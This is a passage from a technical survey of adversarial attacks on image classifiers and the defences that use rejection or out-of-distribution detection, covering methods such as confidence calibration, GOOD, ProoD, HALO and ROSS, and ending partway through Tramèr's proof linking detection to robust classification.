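| ℓ1 (18 on MNIST, 24 elsewhere) | 24.6 / 1.8 | 99.5 / 31.7 | 98.4 / 58.8 |
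| ℓ0 (15 on MNIST, 10 elsewhere) | 23.9 / 14.8 | 73.6 / 3.5 | 74.4 / 23.0 |
| Border of 2 or 3 pixels, changed freely | 73.7 / 0.2 | 33.6 / 3.7 | 78.7 / 66.1 |
| Random noise altered to raise confidence (share accepted) | 100.0 / 0.0 | 86.3 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 |

Against the attack that both methods trained on, confidence calibration does better on SVHN and worse on the other two datasets. It does better against attacks that neither method trained on, often by a very large margin. The main exception is the larger ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, where both methods fail almost completely.

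Real attackers can choose whichever kind of change works best on each image. When Stutz and colleagues used the most effective of the unseen attacks on each test image, the calibrated network's error was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. The error with ordinary adversarial training was at least 99% on all three.

Nearly all of this protection comes from rejection. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, with a single type of attack at the perturbation size used in training, the calibrated network's error was 95.0% when it had to classify every input and 63.0% when it could reject inputs using the confidence threshold. For ordinary adversarial training, the threshold only reduced the error from 61.3% to 60.9%. The calibrated network has almost no robustness without rejection, so it depends on its confidence being low wherever its answer is wrong.

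### Why low confidence beyond the ball is not guaranteed

The training loss includes no attacked images from outside the ball, so it does not determine what the network does there. Stutz and colleagues report that, in practice, confidence is low there too. They plausibly explain that λ falls so steeply that the target is almost flat well before the edge of the ball, and once the network has learned a flat output, nothing in training pushes it to change that output further out. When they blended one MNIST digit gradually into another, the calibrated network's probabilities quickly became uniform and rose again only near the second digit.

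But the network cannot lose confidence everywhere beyond ε, because new, unaltered photographs lie there too. It must distinguish these from altered photographs at distances where it has seen no altered examples. That is easier for digits on a black background than for photographs of animals and vehicles, which may be why the larger ℓ∞ attack succeeded on CIFAR-10. Even inside the ball, the formula only sets a target, and only for the attacked images produced during training. Guaranteeing low confidence throughout a region requires a proven upper bound on confidence there, which some out-of-distribution detectors compute.

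There were also signs that the calibrated network's robustness came partly from attacks failing to find inputs that would fool it. On SVHN, an attack of 200 steps starting from the original image produced an error of 5.0%, one of 1,000 steps produced 22.8%, and all the ℓ∞ attacks together produced 39.1%. Against ordinary adversarial training, the same 200-step and 1,000-step attacks produced errors of 46.2% and 49.9%. Because the calibrated network's error depended so much on the attacker's effort, a better attack may well raise it further.

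The attack by Stutz and colleagues raises the probability of whichever wrong class is currently ahead, which may be a poor target when all the probabilities are close to a tenth. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built an attack that targets each wrong class separately, tries several step sizes, and keeps the most confident result. They retrained the calibrated networks and measured robust accuracy with detection, rejecting about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets.

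| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Calibrated, attack by Stutz and colleagues | Calibrated, all attacks by Chen and colleagues | Ordinary adversarial training with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

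The extrapolation to larger ℓ∞ changes still holds on MNIST. It does not hold on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the calibrated network does slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training with a threshold. Chen and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ attacks, so the gains against other distances may be real, but the evidence for them comes from the same kind of search that proved too weak for ℓ∞.

### The cost of rejecting a barely changed image

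All these scores count rejecting an altered image as a success, including the stop sign with a small sticker. Chen and colleagues object that such a rejection can be harmful and avoidable, because the classifier could have read a slightly altered sign correctly. If the sign is heavily altered, a correct answer may be impossible and rejection may be the best option left. They conclude that the penalty for a rejection should never increase as the change gets larger.

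They call this setting stratified rejection and propose two cost functions for rejecting an image that has been changed by size r. The step cost is 1 if r is at most α₀ε and 0 otherwise. The ramp cost is (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls from 1 for an untouched image to 0 at the full budget ε. For each image, the attacker picks the worst outcome, which is a loss of 1 if some change within ε leads to an accepted wrong answer, and otherwise the highest rejection cost that a change can force. The total robust loss is the average over images. If α₀ is 0, only rejecting the untouched image has a cost, and the loss is one minus the robust accuracy with detection. If α₀ is 1, every rejection within the budget counts as an error, as though the system had no reject option.

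The calibrated network does very badly once rejecting slightly changed images counts as an error. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, its loss rises from 0.723 when α₀ is 0 to 1.000, the worst possible score, when α₀ is 0.05. That setting covers changes of less than half a brightness step. On MNIST at the 0.4 budget, Chen and colleagues made the network reject 99.3% of test images using changes no larger than 0.02.

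This follows from the training target. A change of 0.02 is a fifteenth of the budget used in training on MNIST, and at that distance the formula sets the target confidence at about 0.55. This is below the threshold of 0.85 that Stutz and colleagues obtained on MNIST, so a network that matched its target perfectly would reject such an image.

Stutz and colleagues also tested images with common kinds of damage not caused by an attacker. The calibrated network rejected every image with certain kinds of random noise. They count this as a success because it leaves no wrong answers, but the system would also reject every picture from a camera that produces such noise.

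A plain confidence threshold on an ordinary adversarially trained network doesn't have this weakness. Its loss on CIFAR-10 rises only from 0.500 to 0.501 when α₀ goes from 0 to 0.05, because the network is trained to be confident on slightly altered images.

### Rejecting when nearby answers disagree

Chen and colleagues propose a rule that accepts small changes and rejects large ones. The rule rejects an input if the classifier gives a different answer for a nearby input.

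Suppose the budget is 8 brightness steps, and every image is classified correctly and lies more than 6 steps from the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. The system rejects any input that has such a point within 2 steps. If an attacker changes an image by up to 4 steps, it is still more than 2 steps from any change of answer, so the system accepts it and classifies it correctly. A larger change, up to the full 8 steps, can cause a rejection but cannot get a wrong answer accepted. If it did, every point within 2 steps of the altered image would have the same wrong answer, including a point 2 steps back towards the original. That point is at most 6 steps from the original, where the classifier's answer is still correct.

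The general theorem, which Chen and colleagues prove for two classes, lets the system reject anything within δε of a change of answer. Suppose rejections count as errors for changes of up to αε. The system's error is then no higher than the original classifier's ordinary robust error at the budget

max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

A larger δ reduces the second term, because a wider rejection zone catches attacks that go further past the boundary. But it increases the first term, because the zone also catches more of the slightly altered images. No choice of δ avoids this tradeoff in general, since for some data no system can do better than the bound. The guarantee also depends on the classifier's robustness. If the classifier changes its answer close to most images, the rule has to reject those images or risk accepting errors.

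In practice, the system starts with an adversarially trained classifier and classifies the input x. It then runs a short attack on x, looking within a "consistency radius" for a point where the classifier gives a different answer. If the attack succeeds, the system rejects x. Chen and colleagues set the radius, which serves as the rejection threshold, by increasing it until the system rejected about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and about 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. This gave a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness steps, for the other two. The rule needs no retraining, but it slows each classification because the attack takes 10 or 20 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. A failed attack also doesn't prove that the answer is the same throughout the radius, so the theorem holds only for a perfect search.

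To test the rule, Chen and colleagues wrote two kinds of attack. One looks for a wrong answer that stays the same after the system's own internal attack, so that the system accepts it. The other tries to make the system reject small changes, usually by lowering the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, the rule achieved a robust accuracy with detection of 56.7% at 8/255 and 17.1% at 16/255. A confidence threshold on the same kind of network achieved 50.0% and 10.5%. The loss was 0.433 whether α₀ was 0, 0.05 or 0.1, so very small changes did not help the attacker.

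Larger changes can still force rejections, though how often they succeed depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, with a stronger variant of adversarial training called TRADES, 45.9% of images withstand every attack even when all rejections within the budget count as errors. Without the reject option, the figure is only slightly higher, at 48.7%. On MNIST, with the same kind of training and rejections again counted as errors, only 0.4% of images withstand every attack, so almost any digit can be forced into rejection. The consistency radius is a third of the attacker's budget on MNIST and about a sixth on CIFAR-10. Under a ramp penalty with t = 2, which penalizes rejecting medium-sized changes fairly heavily, the rule does worse on MNIST than a plain confidence threshold.

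Another kind of consistency check takes less compute because it makes small changes to the input without searching for the worst one. In the 2026 test of 14 models, the consistency score rated attacked images worse than clean ones 83% of the time at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 73% at 8/255, far better than confidence did. But the attacks in that test were not designed to evade the detector. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* does not test stronger adaptive attacks or claim robustness.

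### Does better adversarial training improve rejection?

Adversarial training has improved since 2020. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested whether more robust networks are also better at rejecting their remaining errors. It compared six existing training methods, not including the two by Stutz and Chen, using the same networks and training budget for each. It then attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. It measured rejection by how many errors a system accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better.

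Accuracy and rejection quality were only weakly related. Ordinary adversarial training averaged 68.05% accuracy over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. IKL-AT, a 2024 method, raised this to 69.90%, but its rejection score was slightly worse, at 8.00 compared with 7.85 (lower is better). Under attack, classifiers made many errors with confidence too high for a threshold to catch. With the risk of error capped at 5%, three of the existing methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images.

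Sournac and colleagues treat attacked images in the opposite way from confidence-calibrated training. Their network outputs "evidence" for each class, and the system rejects an input when the resulting probabilities are too evenly spread. During training, an attack changes the evidence as much as it can within the perturbation ball, and the network learns to keep the evidence close to its value for the clean image. A slightly altered image should therefore keep both its label and its confidence, which avoids the needless rejections that Chen and colleagues criticised. Average accuracy rose to 71.84%, against 70.29% for the best existing trade-off, and the rejection score improved from 7.68 to 6.52.

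These figures probably make all seven methods look better than they are. AutoAttack searches for any wrong answer and doesn't account for the rejection rule, so some of the errors it finds have low confidence and are easy to reject. An attacker who knew the rule would search for high-confidence errors, as Stutz and colleagues did when they attacked their own network.

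## Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

Stutz and colleagues trained their confidence-calibrated network to be less confident on altered versions of familiar images. A deployed classifier also receives out-of-distribution images, and an attacker can target the detector meant to reject these unfamiliar images. The attacker can alter an unfamiliar image until the detector accepts it, so that a chimpanzee is classified as, say, a dog. Altering a familiar image until the detector rejects it causes a false alarm.

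Papers on this subject mostly report AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the share of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the detector rates the unfamiliar image as more unusual. Random guessing gives 50%. Under attack, the attacker alters images to make their scores as misleading as possible, and AUROC can fall to 0%.

### Why confidence rises far from the training data

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number will produce a confidence close to 1.

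Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within one region the same units are active throughout, so each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, which means that a ray that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class k is

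f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k no longer change. Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over another class l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + a_k − a_l, which grows in proportion to α. The confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over class l)), summed over the other classes,

and it tends to 1 as the leads grow. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest v_k · x, which almost never happens in a trained network. With ten classes and a lead of exactly α over each of the others, the confidence is 23% at α = 1, 94% at α = 5 and 99.96% at α = 10.

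A confidence threshold cannot catch these inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make networks less confident, only means that α has to be larger.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested random noise images, scaling each one until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the scaled images to legal pixel values, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

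Their remedy, called ACET, was to train on noise images too, teaching the network to spread its probabilities evenly on them. During training, an attack first searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise, and 100% once an attacker could change each value by up to 0.3. With ACET, the average confidence under attack was 11.2%, barely above the 10% of a random guess, and the error on clean images did not rise. Scaling still worked, as expected, because ACET changes the network's weights and the theorem holds for almost any weights. The median factor on CIFAR-10 rose only from 8.1 to 45.3.

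### The Mahalanobis score

A network's internal activity may be more useful for detecting anomalies than its final probabilities. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee, Lee and colleagues used this activity to compute one score for detecting both unfamiliar and adversarial inputs.

Let h(x) be the activity of a layer on input x, μ_c its average over the training images of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activity varies around those averages. The score is

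M(x) = max over c of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Apart from the minus sign, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. It scales each deviation by the standard deviation in that direction, so a deviation of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance if the standard deviation is 1, and 400 if it is 0.1.

Lee and colleagues first nudge the input slightly in the direction that raises the score, which they found separates familiar from unfamiliar images better. They also compute the score at several layers and combine the results with learned weights. With a CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images, the full method detected 96.4% of images from SVHN, a collection of street numbers, while a plain confidence threshold detected 32.5%. They had tuned the method on 1,000 SVHN images. When they tuned it on simple adversarial examples instead, without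 any unfamiliar images, it detected 75.8%.

The detector's ranking score on CIFAR-10 was 95.8% against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 93.9% when the detector had been tuned only on a much simpler attack. But these attacks targeted only the classifier, and tests of that kind had made several 2017 detectors look better than they were. The Mahalanobis distance is a smooth function of the network's activity, so an attacker can follow its gradient too. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, did this to a version of the score that uses a single layer. They started from 200 noise images and searched near each for an image that the detector would rate as more typical than the median familiar image. The search succeeded every time on all five datasets, and on three of them the detector's ranking score was 0.0%.

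### Attacking the whole detector

By 2022, researchers had designed several detectors to withstand attack. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2022) found three weaknesses in how these researchers had tested their detectors. Some had attacked the classifier instead of the detector, some had allowed only tiny changes to the images, such as 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and some had not altered the in-distribution images.

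The new test used an "end-to-end" attack, which follows the gradient of the detector's final score through the whole network. The attack changes familiar images to make them score as less familiar, and unfamiliar images to make them score as more familiar. With changes of up to 8/255, almost all the earlier defences did worse than random guessing on CIFAR-10. An attacker can make a detector do worse than random guessing because the detector's score depends on the image, whereas random guesses do not.

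In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) later tested some of the same defences with the same budget, using CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, as the unfamiliar images. ALOE, which trains on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images, scored 73.8% without an attack and 31.9% when the attacker altered both kinds. OSAD, which adds denoising layers and learns to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones, fell from 74.5% to 33.2%.

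Azizmalayeri and colleagues also proposed a replacement, ATD. It feeds the internal activity of an adversarially trained classifier to a second network, the discriminator, which decides whether the image is familiar. The discriminator trains on attacked familiar images, attacked unfamiliar ones, and artificial activity patterns from a generator that learns to fool it. The generator matters because no collection of unfamiliar training images can cover everything the system may meet. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that ATD clearly outperformed the earlier methods. But in the 2025 measurements against CIFAR-100, it scored 80.1% without an attack and 35.0% when both familiar and unfamiliar images were attacked, which is also well below guessing.

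### A classifier that knows where its data lie

A different line of work tries to prove that confidence stays low, so that no cleverer attack can overturn the result. Meinke and Hein began with the problem of confidence far from the data. Their classifier considers two explanations for an input x. It may come from the familiar data, in which case an ordinary network's probability q(y|x) for class y applies. Or it may come from somewhere else, in which case all M classes are equally likely. The final probability is an average of the two, weighted by how well each explanation fits:

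p(y|x) = [p_in(x) · q(y|x) + p_out(x) / M] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)].

The densities p_in and p_out estimate how common inputs like x are among familiar and unfamiliar images. Each is a sum of about 100 Gaussian bumps, which training fits to the familiar images and to 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small, varied pictures. The guarantee comes from requiring every bump in p_out to be at least twice as wide as the widest bump in p_in, so that p_out shrinks more slowly with distance. For two bumps with the same centre and widths σ and 2σ, the ratio p_in/p_out falls with distance r in proportion to exp(−3r²/8σ²). Far enough out, p_out dominates the average and the final confidence approaches 1/M, however high q's confidence is.

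The same structure gives a bound for a whole ball around an input. Distances to the centres of the bumps limit how large p_in can get within the ball and how small p_out can get. Call the ratio of those two limits b. The confidence anywhere in the ball is then at most

(1/M) · (1 + Mb) / (1 + b).

With ten classes and b = 0.01, that is 10.9%.

Meinke and Hein attacked noise images within the largest balls where their own classifier's confidence was provably at most 1.1 times that of a random guess. Within these balls, attacks always succeeded against a plain confidence threshold and against outlier exposure, a widely used method that trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a large collection of unrelated images. ACET, for which attacks succeeded on at most 3.5% of noise images, did nearly as well as the new classifier. The guarantee barely reduced accuracy, with a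 CIFAR-10 error of 5.8% compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network.

But noise is an easy case because it lies far from any photograph. Gaussian bumps are too crude to separate photographs of one kind of thing from photographs of another. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein tested the method on CIFAR-100 images in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Changes of only 0.01 per value, about 2.5 brightness steps, lowered its ranking score from 93.0% to 23.3%, and the proven bound gave no useful guarantee on these images.

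### GOOD: capping confidence around each unfamiliar image

Bitterwolf and colleagues developed GOOD to obtain guarantees for natural images. The method computes an upper limit on the network's confidence throughout an ℓ∞ ball around an unfamiliar image and trains the network to make that limit small.

The calculation, called interval bound propagation, starts from the range of each pixel, x − ε to x + ε, and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a unit doubles one input and subtracts another. If the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the unit's output is at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 and at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. For a layer with weights W, offset b, and inputs between l and u, the general rule is

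upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,
lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero.

At the last layer this gives, for each pair of classes, an upper limit U_kl on how far class k can lead class l. The confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

max over k of 1 / Σ exp(−U_kl), summed over all l, with U_kk = 0.

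If no class among ten can lead any other by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed 23%. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 network's confidence provably stays below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of a picture of a chimpanzee.

Training minimises the usual loss on familiar images plus log(U²/2 + 1) on each unfamiliar one, where U is the largest of the U_kl. Early in training U is very large, and the logarithm keeps it from outweighing the usual loss.

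GOOD worked well on SVHN. The network classified 96.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary one. Its guaranteed ranking score, computed from the proven limits, was at least 97.3% against each of four kinds of unfamiliar image, with changes of up to 0.03. The MNIST results were less consistent. For unfamiliar images of handwritten letters, the ranking score was 99.0% without an attack and 53.8% under attack with changes of up to 0.3, and the guaranteed score was only 3.3%.

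CIFAR-10 was harder. The unfamiliar training images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which includes pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes even after filtering. The network was therefore trained to be both confident and unconfident about similar pictures. With the full penalty, the ranking score against clean CIFAR-100 images was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary network. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of the unfamiliar images, the clean score rose to 85.6%, but the guaranteed score fell from 54.2% to 42.3%.

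GOOD combines a useful score on clean images with a limit on the damage an attack can do. Its guarantee of 42.3% is below the 50% that a detector would guarantee by giving every image the same score, but such a detector would be useless even without an attack. Outlier exposure scored 92.4% on clean images but fell to 11.0% under attack.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 90.1%. Accuracy is much lower when the same kind of interval bounds must prove that the classifier's answer is right around familiar images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% with a budget of 2/255. Presumably proving low confidence reduces accuracy less because the network's output can be flat around an unfamiliar image, whereas near familiar images it has to distinguish the classes.

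### ProoD: a certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Interval bounds treat a unit's inputs at each step as if they could all take their worst values at once, so the calculated ranges are wider than the real ones, and the excess grows with each layer. GOOD therefore needs fairly shallow networks, which limits its accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this limit by splitting the work between two networks.

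A small network of five layers, the discriminator, estimates the probability d(x) that an input is familiar. An ordinary deep classifier gives class probabilities q(y|x). The method, ProoD, combines them in much the same way as the density-based classifier does:

p(y|x) = d(x) · q(y|x) + (1 − d(x)) / K,

where K is the number of classes. Since q is never more than 1, the confidence anywhere in a ball is at most

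(K − 1)/K · D + 1/K,

where D is an upper limit on d in that ball. If interval bounds show that d stays below 0.3 and there are ten classes, the confidence stays below 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37. This holds even if the attacker has complete control over q, so nobody has to prove anything about the deep network. The combination also leaves the order of the classes unchanged, which is why accuracy hardly suffers.

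The discriminator is trained using d(x) for unaltered familiar images and the upper limit on d(x) around each unfamiliar one. Training treats both kinds as equally common, which makes d(x) low even for many familiar images. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's output before it is converted to a probability. They chose Δ = 3 on CIFAR-10, which multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by about 20. A larger Δ improves detection on unaltered images but weakens the guarantee.

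ProoD also addresses the overconfidence along a ray described in Hein's theorem. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and its inputs are never negative because they come from ReLUs. Far out along a ray, those inputs normally grow without limit, so the layer's output falls without limit, d(x) tends to 0, and the confidence tends to 1/K.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 classifiers with SVHN as the unfamiliar data. The attack changes only the SVHN images, by up to 0.01. All the figures come from Meinke and colleagues, who retrained the earlier methods. ATOM adds an extra class for unfamiliar images and attacks some of them during training.

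| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ranking score, no attack | Ranking score, attacked | Ranking score, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% version | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
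| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD's score under attack nearly equals its guaranteed score, so better attacks could hardly lower it. The discriminator has the strongest guarantee but is poor at recognising unaltered SVHN images, and the classifier makes up for that when there is no attack. The guarantee is weaker on harder tasks, such as when the familiar data is CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, where it was 19.7% against SVHN.

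### What these guarantees leave out

Even ProoD's guarantee is not enough to run a detector on, because a deployed system needs a threshold and a ranking score of 53.3% does not imply that any particular threshold works. Meinke and colleagues checked the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, and found that no current method could give a useful bound on how many attacked unfamiliar images would be accepted.

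The guarantees also apply only to a ball around a given image. An attacker who can choose the starting image may look for one on which the network is already confident, such as a handwritten letter l for a digit classifier.

The biggest gap is that GOOD and ProoD limit confidence only around unfamiliar images and prove nothing about altered familiar ones. An attacker can still alter a picture of a dog so that it is classified as a cat, and the discriminator may well accept the picture because it does look familiar. An attacker can also lower the confidence on the picture until the system rejects it. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out robustness around familiar images, partly because it reduces accuracy. They also argue that the right answer is not always clear, since an image with ordinary camera noise is still familiar, while other small changes may make it highly atypical. Users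 who want robustness around both kinds of image can pair ProoD's discriminator with a robust classifier.

### Training for both kinds of robustness

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested whether adversarial training of the classifier also makes the detector robust, using a toy problem in which every input is a point in the plane. Two square regions held the two familiar classes, and two more, in opposite corners, held unfamiliar points. The regions were far enough apart that a perfect solution existed even if the attacker moved every point by the full budget. They trained the same small network in four ways and rejected points with confidence below 0.9.

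Without attacks in training, the network classified and detected all unaltered points correctly, but small changes pushed some of them across the classification and detection boundaries. When training included attacks only on familiar points, the network classified those points correctly everywhere within the attacker's reach, but some altered unfamiliar points still passed as familiar. Training with attacks only on unfamiliar points produced the opposite failure. The network withstood both kinds of attack only when it was trained on both. This is because attacking familiar points widens the region of the plane around them where the network is correct and confident, but does not train it to have low confidence around unfamiliar points.

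Their method, HALO, carries this over to images. For a familiar image x with label y, the loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ · L(f(x̃), ỹ).

L is the ordinary classification loss, and KL measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The second term penalises the largest shift that an attack within the budget can cause. The third, the "helper" term, uses an image x̃ altered twice as far as the attack went, with the label ỹ that an ordinary network gives to x + δ. It discourages the network from holding on to its answer too far beyond the budget, a habit of adversarial training that costs accuracy. For an unfamiliar image the loss is

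KL(f(x), even probabilities) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)),

so the network learns to be unsure and to stay unsure under attack. The detector's score measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities.

The table gives ranking scores based on figures from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, and the attack budget is 8/255. HALO builds on TRADES, which attacks only familiar images during training.

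| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| OSAD | 79.1% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 39.6% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

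ATOM behaves as the toy experiment predicts. It trains on attacked unfamiliar images, and it has some resistance to attacks on those but almost none to attacks on familiar images. TRADES fits the prediction less well, because it never trains on unfamiliar images but still does better than ALOE, which trains on attacks of both kinds, when both kinds are attacked. On real images, robust classification carries over to detection to some extent, and attacking both kinds in training does not guarantee a good detector. How the losses are balanced seems to matter as much. ATD's average depends heavily on MNIST, where it scores 95.5% with both kinds attacked. Without MNIST, its average is 39.6%, and HALO's is 58.8%.

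HALO is clearly the best of these methods overall, but 61.8% is not much above guessing. Attacking both kinds of image is a severe test, since it pushes them towards each other and in effect doubles the attack budget. The figures are also upper limits on the true robustness, because they come from an attack of only 40 gradient steps. Meinke and colleagues used up to 500 steps, several kinds of starting point and an attack that needs no gradients. They did this because a network trained to be flat around unfamiliar images can have a gradient of exactly zero, which gives an ordinary attack no direction to follow. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did test HALO against two black-box attacks, which do not use the network's gradients.

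### Smoothing the score in 2026

Unlike HALO, which requires training a new network, ROSS, a method from May 2026, works with an existing one. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) start from the observation that some detectors resist attacks that push confidence in one direction but remain vulnerable to attacks that push it in the other. Two examples are ODIN, which nudges each input towards higher confidence before scoring it, and PRO, which nudges it towards lower confidence.

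ROSS adds random noise to the input several times and scores each noisy copy with an existing detector, on a scale where higher means more familiar. It takes the median m of the scores and their typical distance s from that median. A few extreme scores barely affect either number. Stoica and colleagues found that scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more under noise, so they give stable images a bonus:

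score = min(T, m) + max(0, m − T) · (1 + λ/s).

T is the 5th percentile of m on held-out familiar images, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose T is 0.8, λ is 0.1 and m is 0.9. An image with s = 0.05 scores 1.1, and one with s = 0.2 scores 0.95. An image with m below T gets no bonus, because some very unfamiliar images have stable but low scores.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ROSS beat earlier methods by up to 40 points of ranking score under attack, and it was robust in both directions. More noise makes it more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Even without an attack, the smoothed median alone let through 61.7% of CIFAR-100 images at a threshold that rejects 5% of CIFAR-10 images.

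The resistance has been shown only empirically, without a certificate. Stoica and colleagues attribute it partly to computing the median and the spread without gradients. That is a weak reason for confidence, since an attacker can still use gradients of the underlying network. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector could be adapted to look for an image whose noisy copies mostly score well. The stability bonus may help such an attacker. Far out along Hein's ray, an ordinary network's confidence is close to 1 and a little noise hardly changes it, so with a confidence-based score ROSS should give inputs there an especially large bonus.

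## The proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tests of a detector are weak evidence that it withstands attack, because a stronger attack may appear later. Tramèr found a way to check a detector's published results without attacking it, by working out what they would imply about classifiers that have no reject option. Researchers have attacked such classifiers with standard methods for years, so they know fairly well how robust the best ones are.

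Tramèr proved that two claims about CIFAR-10 are equivalent if computing time is unlimited. The first is that a classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The second is that a system that can reject inputs has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. Researchers would have been sceptical of the first claim in 2021, when the best known figure without extra training data was about 79%. The second may sound more believable, because rejecting an attacked image seems easier than classifying it.

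### From a robust detector to a slow classifier

The robust risk of a classifier f at distance ε is the chance that an attacker can make it fail on a randomly drawn input x with true class y:

P[ f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ within ε of x ].

For a system that can reject, the robust risk with detection is

P[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is a wrong class for some x̂ within ε of x ].

This is 1 minus the robust accuracy with detection, so rejecting x itself still counts as a failure.

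Suppose a detector's robust risk with detection is β at ε. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier whose robust risk at ε/2 is at most β. If the detector accepts an input x̂, the classifier returns the detector's class. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's class for that point. If there is no such point, it guesses.

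This works for any original input x on which the detector is robust. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε/2, producing x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it also gives the right class, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find an accepted point, because the detector accepts x and x lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any accepted point the search finds has the right class, because it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and within that distance the detector either gives the right class or rejects.

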